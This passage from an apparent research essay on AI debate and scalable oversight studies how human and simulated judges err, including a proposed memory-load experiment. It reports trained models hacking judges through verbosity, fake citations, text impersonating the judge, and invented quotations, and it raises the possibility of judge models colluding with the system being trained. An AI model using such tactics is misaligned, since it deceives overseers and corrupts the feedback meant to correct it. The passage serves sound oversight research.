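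Each of 369 people judged one debate, with a small bonus for naming the culprit. On average, the techniques moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2). This is roughly the effect of adding a technique to a plain debate. Moving a technique from one side to the other had about twice that effect. People chose the first speaker 67% of the time when that side used the technique and 50% when its opponent did. None of the four techniques had a statistically significant effect by itself, but far fewer people saw each one, and all four estimates were in the same direction.

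Liu and colleagues showed every debate to six language models and kept a rewritten one only if it moved at least one model towards the manipulated side and none away from it. People saw only the rewritten debates that passed this filter. The 8.6 points therefore measure the effect of selected rhetoric, and ordinary jargon might have a smaller effect. Training would also select for whatever persuades the judge, probably much more strongly than this filter did. Because people never saw the rejected debates, we can't tell from the study whether people and models fall for the same ones.

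Judges were right 63% of the time when the true side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. Liu and colleagues treat this as an effect of speaking order, but the order was fixed within each story. The true side spoke first in two stories and second in two others, and the second pair may have been harder to judge.

### Would a three-chunk judge fall for them?

Nobody has tried these debates on a capacity-limited judge, so the last column of the table gives predictions from the CHREST loop described earlier. In that loop, each side gets credit for the chunks it still has in the store at the end.

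| Technique | Shift in people's verdicts, in points (95% interval) | Likely effect on a three-chunk judge |
|---|---|---|
| Verbosity | 11.1 (−0.8 to 22.3) | Helps the speaker |
| Anchoring | 9.2 (−2.4 to 20.4) | Helps if the first claim is the largest chunk |
| Jargon | 7.2 (−3.9 to 17.8) | Hurts the speaker |
| Fallacies | 7.1 (−3.9 to 18.0) | Some kinds help |

Verbosity should help a debater because each extra statement can push one of the opponent's out of the memory store. In the experiment, the wordy side also had an extra supporting reason, so people may have been responding partly to content.

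Anchoring depends on CHREST protecting the largest chunk in its store, which can keep a detailed opening claim there for the whole debate. Without that protection, the judge leans towards whoever spoke last.

A memory limit can account for only some of the fallacies a judge misses. To notice a straw man, a judge has to compare it with what the opponent actually said, which the judge may have forgotten. But even a judge with unlimited memory could assume that one event caused another because it came first, if the judge doesn't know why that inference is bad.

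Jargon would probably lead CHREST and people to err in opposite directions. A lay reader may take technical language as a sign of expertise. CHREST may miss the speaker's other points while learning an unfamiliar term. Debaters trained against this judge would probably learn to speak plainly, and their developer would get no warning that jargon persuades people.

Judges' accuracy may depend as much on what they pay attention to as on how much they can remember. Among the 242 of 369 participants who explained their verdicts, those who focused on physical evidence, such as the lunch, were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for those who focused on other things, such as motive. This doesn't prove that looking for physical evidence helps, since the physical clues may have been clearer in the easier stories. But a modeller who gives the simulated judge a rule for what to remember is also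 deciding how well it can solve the case.

### Deferring to the machine

People who know that an AI is usually right may stop checking it. Automation bias is the tendency to assume that a machine's answer is correct and to pay too little attention to contrary information. Confirmation bias is the broader tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes. *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) looked for both in scalable oversight.

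Recchia and colleagues began by reanalysing an apparent success of human oversight, a 2022 experiment by Samuel Bowman and colleagues in which people who could chat with a language model answered hard questions better than either people or the model alone. On factual questions, people who answered correctly had sent the model an average of 4.5 messages, compared with 5.6 for those who answered incorrectly, and people did best when they sent none. Recchia and colleagues suggest that many participants answered when they knew the answer and otherwise copied the model.

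A made-up example shows how well copying the model can work. Suppose a person knows the answers to 30% of a set of four-option questions and guesses the rest, which gives a score of 47.5%. The model gets 60% right, both on the questions the person knows and on the ones they don't. If the person copies the model whenever they would have guessed, the pair scores 72%, more than either scores alone, although the person hasn't checked any of the model's answers. On questions so hard that the person knows none of the answers, the pair scores the same as the model, so the person adds nothing in the situation where oversight matters most.

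In the main study, Recchia and colleagues gave 106 freelancers 48 such questions each. The questions had two options and covered contract law, evidence law, surgery and translation from Lojban, an invented language. For each question, participants gave an initial probability, then saw an answer from GPT-4, which they knew was right "most of the time, but not all of the time". They then researched the question online for about 20 minutes, without other AI systems, and gave a final probability. Half also received GPT-4's suggestions about what to look up.

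GPT-4 was right on 75% of the questions. The people finished at 74% without the suggestions and 73% with them. Each had done about 16 hours of research and could have scored as well by copying GPT-4 every time.

Research also made people more confident in GPT-4's wrong answers, although less so than in its right ones. One participant who couldn't resolve a legal question wrote, "I had no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided". Others trusted the AI's answer more because they had found nothing to contradict it, which is weak evidence if they wouldn't know where to look.

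CHREST might reproduce part of this, because a judge whose largest chunk was GPT-4's answer might look mainly for details that fit it. But CHREST has no mechanism for trusting a source more because it has usually been right. A modeller would have to add one, perhaps a rule to defer whenever the store is full. Such a rule has some support, since a review that Recchia and colleagues cite found that mental load worsens automation bias.

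They stress that they tested only simple methods and that the results provide little evidence about scalable oversight in general. The main study had no opposing debater, who might have pointed out the contradictions the participants missed.

### Judge hacking

An opposing debater helps only if the judge believes the debater who is right. In judge hacking, a debater wins by exploiting the judge's systematic errors instead of by being right. The opponent may point out exactly what is wrong with the debater's case and still lose, whereas in an obfuscated argument neither debater can find the flaw.

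Liu and colleagues told their debaters which techniques to use, so they did not show that debaters would discover them in training. There is some evidence that models can learn in training to persuade a model judge. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) concerns reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a language model supplies the rewards. The researchers used mathematics problems with known answers, so they could tell when the judge was wrong. When they trained a single model directly on the judge's rewards, the rewards kept rising because the model learned to convince the judge, which was often easier than solving the problem. Adding an opponent reduced this, according to the researchers' summary.

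One of the judges is told to ignore persuasive language and to reject solutions that cite advanced results without proving them. It is also warned that Alice may cite results that don't exist. A developer can write such instructions only for tricks that somebody has already thought of.

*Quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments* found a similar benefit from an opponent in an image task. With a judge that did not learn, consultancy became less accurate as the AI grew more capable, while debate's accuracy held steady. But debate barely beat the much simpler method of combining the same judge's verdicts over many randomly masked versions of the image. With judges that did learn, debate and consultancy were about equally effective. The opponent seems to have mainly made the judge harder to hack, which is useful but much less than debate should achieve in theory.

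Systematic errors do more damage in training than random ones, which repeated judgements can average out. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a post from UK AISI, explains that the protocol has to avoid depending on questions people consistently get wrong. Even if people misjudge only one ordinary question in a thousand, debaters trained to win might steer nearly every debate towards the questions people misjudge.

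The post proposes letting Bob overrule the human's answers on a small fraction of questions, ε. In theory, Alice then wins only if her argument would survive errors in any such fraction. The post acknowledges the difficulty of deciding what ε is a fraction of. If it is a fraction of ordinary questions, the debaters could keep to strange questions that all lie within ε, and the human might be wrong every time. When a reader asked how anyone could measure ε without knowing the right answers, the reply was that teams of experts with more time could supply better answers to some of the questions.

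A memory limit causes systematic errors too, so a capacity-limited judge could reveal some hacks before people encounter them, such as padding a speech until the opponent's rebuttal drops out of the judge's memory. It would miss hacks that rely on jargon or misplaced trust, and it would be vulnerable to some that work only on the program. In the invented debate about traffic lights, coding Bob's sentence with two more details changed the winner.

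*Can we trust the judge* proposes covering other weaknesses by building known biases into training. One debater would learn to exploit them while the other stayed fixed. This could work for biases that psychologists have measured well.

### Would a jury help?

Another possible defence is to use several judges, since a trick that works on one may fail on another. As with voting in amplification, this helps only if the judges make different mistakes. Liu and colleagues cite *Judge Hacking in Recursive Debate Protocols* (Voudouris, Witte and Akata, June 2026) among work on both the benefits and the vulnerabilities of such juries.

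If jurors share a bias, a majority vote can make its effect worse. Suppose each juror has a 55% chance of choosing the true answer in a plain debate, and the liar's rhetoric lowers that chance by 8.6 points, the average shift in Liu and colleagues' study. The table shows how often the majority would be right if the jurors' mistakes were otherwise independent.

| Jurors | Plain debate | Liar uses the technique | Points lost |
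|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.0% | 46.4% | 8.6 |
| 3 | 57.5% | 44.6% | 12.9 |
| 9 | 62.1% | 41.2% | 20.9 |

The larger jury does better in a plain debate but worse in a manipulated one, so a debater in training would have more to gain from finding a trick that works on most people.

People seem to share many of their mistakes. Recchia and colleagues estimated how much the probability assigned to the right answer varied between people and between questions. On a question where an average person would put 50% on the right answer, someone one standard deviation better would put about 57%. The average person would put about 70% on a question one standard deviation easier. So the question mattered more than who was answering it. Part of the reason may be that everyone saw the same GPT-4 answer to a given question, but a jury that had watched the same debate would have a similar problem.

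Juries of models have scored little better than single models. In *SLMJury* (2026), the best of ten three-model juries scored 89.61%, 0.06 percentage points above the best single model, because the strongest judges shared most of their mistakes. A jury of models with different weaknesses might do better, but choosing its members requires knowing in advance which model will fail on which question.

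Discussion could help if some jurors notice a trick and warn the rest. In Liu and colleagues' study, the 30% of people who correctly identified the manipulated side chose it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. But they identified it after giving their verdicts, so some may have called a side biased because they had already decided against it. In Carro and colleagues' experiment, discussion made people more confident but not much more accurate.

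Liu and colleagues also suggest having judges assess the evidence, the logic and the replies to counterarguments before they decide. They note that checklists in courts have reduced the differences between judges' decisions. This helps when the differences are random, but a jury would be less useful if its members agreed more closely on a shared mistake.

### Notes, searches and questions

A model that includes only a memory limit can also underestimate people. A judge who has written down "lunch in locker" can compare the note with the mother's statement an hour later while holding only two chunks in memory. Real raters can also reread, look things up and ask questions.

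Recchia and colleagues' data show some benefit from looking things up. Between seeing GPT-4's answer and finishing their research, people without the suggestions roughly doubled the odds they gave to the right answer, equivalent to moving from 50% to 68%. Some of that was just growing confidence in GPT-4, which was right three times out of four. But people moved further towards its right answers than its wrong ones, so the research helped them somewhat to tell the two apart. A simulated judge that cannot search would not reproduce this benefit or the false reassurance that came with it.

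Aids can also add to the load. In the first wave of the study, people who received research suggestions did slightly worse than those who didn't (72% against 74%). The second wave showed no significant difference. Where GPT-4 was wrong, experts thought only 39% of its suggestions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer. Recchia and colleagues think the extra mental load may also have led people to follow the suggestions mechanically.

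We know less about how asking questions and taking extra time affect human judgement. UK AISI's agenda lists these as open questions: whether questioning a strong model helps people tell when it is wrong, which questions work best, and whether people can learn how long to spend on each judgement, since the best policy is to decide quickly when a choice is very easy or very hard. The CHREST loop spends the same time on every 100 words, so it can't reproduce good or bad decisions about how long to spend.

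### Tired and careless raters

Liu and colleagues excluded 31 of the 400 people who completed their study for failing a check on the story or reading faster than 400 words a minute. These people had been offered a bonus for a correct verdict, and an organisation that collects ratings in bulk may not screen out such readers.

CHREST can represent some of this carelessness as a shortage of time. Someone reading at 400 words a minute finishes a 600-word debate in 90 seconds, which is enough time to learn 11 chunks instead of the 18 possible at normal reading speed. But CHREST has no setting for someone who reads at a normal pace while thinking about something else. It also doesn't stop early once it has found an acceptable answer, a habit that *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment* (Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues) lists among the distortions that contaminate human feedback.

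Fatigue is harder to include because there is little data on it for this kind of work. CHREST learns a new chunk as quickly in its five-hundredth debate as in its first. UK AISI expects people who audit AI systems to have trouble staying alert when nearly everything they see is fine, but gives no measurements. Liu and colleagues' task was meant to take about 15 minutes, and Recchia and colleagues spread theirs over several weeks, so neither study shows how judgement declines over a long shift. A modeller could slow CHREST down as the day went on, much as Smith and colleagues did to represent ageing, but would have to guess by how much.

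Raters also differ in what they believe and whom they trust. If a modeller drew each simulated judge's memory capacity from a range of two to six chunks but varied nothing else, the judges would all have the same knowledge, reading speed and rule for reaching a verdict. They would probably share far more of their mistakes than real people do.

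## How could a simulated judge be tested before anyone relies on it?

The obvious test is to give people and a simulated judge the same debates and see whether both start to fail at the same point. Existing debates are poorly suited to this because nobody controlled how much the judge had to hold in mind at once, and harder debates are often longer too. The experiment below keeps the length constant and varies the number of chunks the judge must hold in mind at once from two to six. Nobody has run it, so its predictions are only calculations.

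### An experiment with valves

Two AI debaters argue about whether a siren sounded at an invented waterworks. They take turns giving evidence in lines of about eight words, and each line disappears before the next appears. Every debate has 24 lines. The last two to six lines each report whether a particular valve was open or shut, and both debaters accept these reports. The earlier lines are about other things, and the judge knows in advance that only the valves count. After the last line, the screen tells the judge that the siren sounded if an odd number of valves were open. The judge then names the winner and gives a confidence rating.

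Under this rule, a judge who forgets even one valve can only guess. The rule has to come last because a judge who already knew it could keep a running tally, which has a memory load of only two. For the same reason, each person judges only one debate, as in Carro and colleagues' experiments.

Everyone first practises reading the valve reports, so that "mill valve open" counts as one familiar chunk. During the debate they repeat "the, the, the" aloud to prevent silent rehearsal.

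Half the judges may take notes on paper. Half see each line for three seconds and the rest for ten. Half are novices, and the others become experts by practising for an hour with the valves in two groups of three, until they recognise any combination in a group at sight. Because the subject is invented, the experts know the patterns but not the answers. This matters because Recchia and colleagues found that people's own knowledge had probably contributed to an earlier success of human oversight.

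### What each model predicts

CHREST's learning times make the three-chunk model's prediction precise. At three seconds per line, the program can't start joining the first two valves into one chunk until the second appears at three seconds. Joining them takes eight seconds, so it finishes at 11 seconds, but the fourth valve appears at nine and pushes another out of the store. At ten seconds per line, the program can join each valve to the earlier ones before the next appears. Experts never need more than three places because six valves form two familiar groups.

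A length-only model assumes that judges make more mistakes in longer debates, regardless of how much they have to hold in memory at once. The resource model, the rival theory, assumes that all remembered items share a limited resource. The LLM judge has the whole transcript in its input. The table shows each model's predicted change in accuracy as the number of valves rises.

| Model | Novices, 3 seconds per line | Novices, 10 seconds per line | Anyone with notes | Experts |
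|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three chunks | Sharp fall after three valves | No fall | No fall | No fall |
| Length only | No fall | No fall | No fall | No fall |
| Shared resource | Gradual fall | Gradual fall, perhaps gentler | Little or no fall | Gentler fall |
| LLM judge | No fall | No fall | No fall | No fall |

The LLM judge should be right nearly every time. Doubling the number of irrelevant lines should lower accuracy only if the length-only model is correct.

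If novices without notes do as well with five valves as with three at the faster speed, the three-chunk model is wrong about this task. If they fail at four valves and extra time doesn't help, the three-chunk capacity may be right, but either the eight-second learning time is wrong or people don't join chunks the way the program does.

Average accuracy can't always show whether memory is a fixed store or a shared resource, because people differ in how many chunks they can hold. Suppose judges are right 90% of the time when they remember every valve and 50% otherwise. The middle column of the next table assumes that 10% of people can hold two chunks, 25% three, 30% four, 25% five and 10% six. The last column assumes that the chance of remembering each valve falls steadily from 97% with two valves to 80% with six.

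| Valves | Everyone holds three chunks | Capacity varies from two to six | Shared resource |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90% | 90% | 88% |
| 3 | 90% | 86% | 83% |
| 4 | 50% | 76% | 76% |
| 5 | 50% | 64% | 68% |
| 6 | 50% | 54% | 60% |

The last two columns are almost the same, even though every individual in the middle column has a sharp limit. Telling them apart at five valves would take about 1,100 people. A better approach is to measure each person's capacity beforehand with a separate memory test. A fixed store predicts that people who can hold four chunks will start to fail at five valves, while a shared resource predicts no sharp fall for anyone.

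### How many judges?

About 152 independent judgements per condition would give an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 75% to 60% at the usual 5% significance threshold. The full experiment has 40 conditions (five loads, with or without notes, novices or experts, and two speeds), so it needs 6,080 people. A first study of novices without notes at the faster speed would need only 760.

Showing that notes prevent the drop in accuracy takes more judges, because it means comparing two differences. If accuracy drops from 75% to 60% without notes and stays at 75% with them, the test needs about 280 judges in each of its four conditions.

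The judgements also have to be independent. If four people judge the same debate and their errors have a correlation of 0.2, the requirement rises from 152 judgements to about 243. This is a minor problem for debates about valves, because a program can generate a new one for each person. It is more serious for debates in ordinary prose, which take a lot of work to write and check.

### Fixing the model in advance

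A model with enough adjustable settings can fit almost any result. A researcher who tries five capacities, three verdict rules and two ways of coding the arguments has 30 versions to choose from. If all 30 are wrong and each has an independent 5% chance of fitting the data by luck, there is a 79% chance that at least one will fit.

The researcher should publish the simulated judge's program and its predictions before collecting any human verdicts. The program should fix the judge's memory capacity and learning times, which chunks it already knows, which ones it tries to join, how it reaches a verdict and how it produces a confidence rating. For debates in ordinary prose, the people who code the arguments shouldn't know how human judges voted, since small coding choices can change the simulated judge's verdict.

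Tuning the model on half the debates and testing it on the rest is a weaker alternative. If all the debates have similar topics and styles, a model can pass this test and still fail on a new subject.

### The same mistakes, with similar confidence

A simulated judge can match people's average accuracy while providing no oversight. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, give the example of a judge that believes whatever an AI tells it. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet could choose which answer to defend on some school mathematics questions, it chose the correct one more than 90% of the time, so a judge that believed everything would have been right just as often.

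They propose measuring how much better an AI does by arguing for the truth:

agent score difference = ln(p_true) − ln(p_false)

A simulated judge should give honesty about the same advantage as people do, because debaters would learn from that advantage in training. The advantage can be measured as ln(p_true) − ln(p_false), where p_true is the probability that the judge gives the true answer after an AI has argued for it, and p_false is the probability that the judge gives the false answer after an AI has argued for that instead. If these are 0.8 and 0.6, the advantage is about 0.29. For a judge that believes everything, both are 1 and the advantage is zero.

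The simulated judge should also make its mistakes in the same debates as human judges. Testing this requires a second set of debates in ordinary prose, with many people judging each one. If 75% of people would choose the right answer in a debate, a sample of 40 judges can estimate that share to within about 13 percentage points, which is accurate enough to identify the debates that fool most people.

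A simulated judge's agreement with people needs a correction for chance. Rahman and colleagues' GPT-4o judge agreed with people in 67.9% of debates, against 58% expected by chance. The corrected agreement is (67.9 − 58)/(100 − 58), or about 0.24, where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Because people also disagree with one another, the fair target for a simulated judge is the agreement between two people rather than perfect agreement.

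If judges also rate every claim in a debate, as the untested proposal mentioned earlier suggests, signal detection theory can separate how well they tell true claims from false ones from how willing they are to believe claims in general. The first is called sensitivity, or d′:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

The hit rate is the share of true claims the judge accepts, and the false alarm rate is the share of false claims it accepts. The function z converts a proportion into a distance from the middle of a normal curve, measured in standard deviations.

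Suppose a person accepts 75% of true claims and 25% of false ones, while a simulated judge accepts 95% and 45%. With equal numbers of true and false claims, both are right 75% of the time. But the simulated judge is better at telling true claims from false ones (its d′ is 1.77, compared with 1.35 for the person) and far too willing to accept claims, so a dishonest debater would find it easier to fool.

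A related measure, meta-d′, shows how well a judge's confidence separates its correct ratings from its incorrect ones. Dividing meta-d′ by d′ gives a ratio of about 1 if the judge's confidence makes full use of the information behind the ratings, and less if confidence is a poor guide to accuracy. UK AISI asks whether developers could improve alignment by giving more weight to confident raters during training. That weighting would not help if a simulated judge was confident about the wrong debates.

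Carro and colleagues found that people's highly confident verdicts after a debate were more reliable, and that people who began with less confidence gained more from the debate. A simulated judge should reproduce both patterns. CHREST doesn't produce confidence ratings, so a modeller would need a rule for deriving them, perhaps based on how many more chunks in the store favour one side than the other.

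Rating every claim may make people read more carefully than usual, so some judges should give only a verdict. Judges could also explain their decisions afterwards. In Liu and colleagues' detective debates, two of the eight people who based their verdict on inconsistencies chose the side using rhetorical tricks, compared with 119 of the 188 others. Eight people are too few to establish much, but a larger study could check whether the simulated judge's memory still contains the facts that people mention in their explanations.

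### Training debaters against a stand-in

None of these tests use debates designed to exploit the simulated judge. Training would change that, because debaters would learn to produce whatever the judge rewards.

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, shows how far a judge's verdicts can differ from the truth. A language model answered school mathematics problems and was trained on its own verdicts about which answers were right. Zhou kept its accuracy low by making it answer without reasoning at length. The share of answers it approved rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that was correct stayed at about 20%. Other models accepted the same mistakes. Even when an answer needed approval from three models made by different developers, 55% of the wrong answers passed.

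Making the judge write down its own answer first reduced its approval of wrong answers from 71.9% to 1.2%. But this works only if the judge can solve the problem. In a similar test on programming, this step made the smallest judge slightly worse. People who supervise work they couldn't do themselves are in much the same position.

Zhou's judge heard only one side. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* reports that adding an opposing critic reduced hacking of a judge that was a smaller model than the debaters and did not learn. Without the critic, accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell, and less than a third of the way through training, about 90% of solutions included text that impersonated the judge or a critic. With the critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed close to that level. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between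 that result and the peak without a critic.

The gain in peak accuracy is small, but avoiding the later collapse matters more, because a developer without an answer key wouldn't know when to stop training. The critic also hacked the judge in early trials, winning almost every debate by writing at length until the researchers limited it to 150 words.

In the closest published training experiment to one with a capacity-limited judge, the judge had no hidden reasoning and had to reply in fewer than 50 words. Debaters hacked this weakened judge faster than the normal one. Adding a rebuttal raised accuracy almost to that of the normal judge with a single critique. Without the rebuttal, the critic routinely invented quotations and easily swayed the weakened judge. Final accuracy can therefore look acceptable even when the judge is rewarding made-up evidence.

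Adding an opposing debater helps only some judges. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) compared debate with consultancy for five pairs of models, on programming and logic puzzles. They scored each judge on how well it identified both correct and incorrect answers. Debate raised the score by 7 to 16 points for three pairs and made no significant difference for the other two.

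In the three successful pairs, the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two, the critic had no real advantage and the judge mostly summarised the critic's claims. One of these judges checked the answer for itself in 67–82% of the correct verdicts reviewed under consultancy, but in only 16–31% with a critic. Elasky and colleagues did not train models on the verdicts, and five pairs are too few to establish a general rule. Still, the finding is a reason for caution about CHREST, because a judge that counts the chunks left in its store checks nothing and so may resemble the judges that debate failed to help.

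A developer could look for such problems before training. Arcadia Alignment's *Debate with self play best of n optimization* describes a test in which a model writes many answers and the researchers select the ones the judge rates highest. On a set of programming problems, this selection made answers more persuasive but less accurate, and adding a critic removed the effect. To test a simulated judge, a researcher could select the false arguments it rates most convincing and show them to people, alongside false arguments chosen at random. The selected arguments exploit a human weakness if they fool people more often than the random ones do, and a flaw in the program otherwise.

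Checks also need to continue during training, because accuracy can fall as the AI improves. In *Quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments*, the judge that did not learn had been prepared on randomly chosen parts of images, and consultancy's accuracy fell by between 3.1% and 22.8% as the AI became better at choosing parts to suit its own case. Zhou compared the judge's verdicts with correct answers that played no part in training, and a simulated judge's verdicts could be compared with people's in the same way. The developer would regularly show people a fresh sample of debates and never use their verdicts as rewards. Detecting a rise in disagreement between people and the simulated judge from 10% to 20% takes about 200 debates per check.

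### What the results would justify

If people's accuracy drops sharply at the load their own memory test predicts, a developer could use a capacity-limited judge to decide how much to put into one check, but that result wouldn't justify using the judge to predict whom people will believe. If the length-only model does best, shortening debates matters more than splitting up their steps. If accuracy falls gradually at every load, even small reductions in load are worthwhile, and debaters should probably restate the premises they rely on. If an LLM judge matches people throughout, these debates don't need a separate model of memory.

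Testing a protocol such as debate with a simulated judge takes extra care, because the result may depend on how the judge compares with people.

| Judge | The protocol fails | The protocol succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| At least as able as people in every relevant way | Evidence against the protocol | Little evidence about people |
| More limited than people | Little evidence, since people might cope | Evidence for the protocol, but only where limited capacity causes the errors |

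Suppose debate works with a simulated judge that can hold two chunks in memory. People who can hold four should then have enough memory for the same debates, but they might still misjudge them because of jargon or misplaced trust in the AI. The result therefore supports debate only for questions where memory is the main obstacle.

A protocol's failure with a simulated judge is informative about human judges only if the simulated judge is as able as people, and high accuracy doesn't guarantee that. In Carro and colleagues' experiment, Claude Sonnet 4 did worse after debates, but this is weak evidence against debate with human judges, since people seem to have been better at using the arguments. Researchers should compare the simulated judge with people on the skills the protocol relies on, including checking claims and changing its mind for good reasons.

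These rules also assume that a more able judge never does worse. This assumption is reasonable for a fixed set of debates but less safe in training, where debaters adapt to each judge and might find tricks that work only on the more able one.

### Good human input and unfamiliar questions

The safety case for debate that UK AISI sketched in 2025 depends on an assumption called "good human input", which is that human judgements, or simulations of them, reward correct answers reliably enough on the questions judges will face. For a simulated judge, this means assuming that both people's systematic errors and the simulation's systematic departures from people are limited. If people are wrong on 5% of questions and the simulation differs from them on another 5%, the simulation could be wrong on 10%.

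The valve experiment would test both claims, but only for valves, because the researcher knows the right answers there. UK AISI suggests using trial debates as evidence about people, but lists reasons why these might not be enough: nobody knows how low the error rate has to be, results from subjects with checkable answers may not carry over to other subjects, and people may have biases that no one has thought to test.

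UK AISI's main concern about simulating the judge is that the judge model might deliberately misrepresent human judgement, perhaps in collusion with the system being trained. CHREST has no goals and is far too simple to do this, but it may be a poor model of people.

Even an accurate simulation may become inaccurate when the questions change. Commenting on the safety case, Wei Dai, a writer on AI alignment, worried that debate could push simulated humans into situations unlike any in their training. Real people could have the same problem, since a completely new kind of question may confuse them or take them a long time to think through, and a debater might find an unusual argument that works like a jailbreak. UK AISI plans to keep later questions similar to those in training and to continue training the system during use. Dai replied that the same drift could happen during the debaters'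 original training.

Optimisation makes such drift more likely. Bowkis and colleagues expect optimisation to concentrate an AI's mistakes among those human reviewers are least likely to catch. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* points out that developers can at least observe which questions trained debaters put to the judge. They could give a sample of those questions to people who have plenty of time and expert help, and repeat the comparison with the simulated judge.

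Geoffrey Irving, who leads this work at UK AISI, broadly agreed with Dai and suggested looking for protocols that report uncertainty when the questions drift too far from familiar ones. Such protocols would make the AI less useful on new problems, where people may need it most. A CHREST judge could provide a crude warning of drift, because it can report how much of a debate matches none of its stored chunks. But it would miss an unfamiliar kind of argument made in familiar words.
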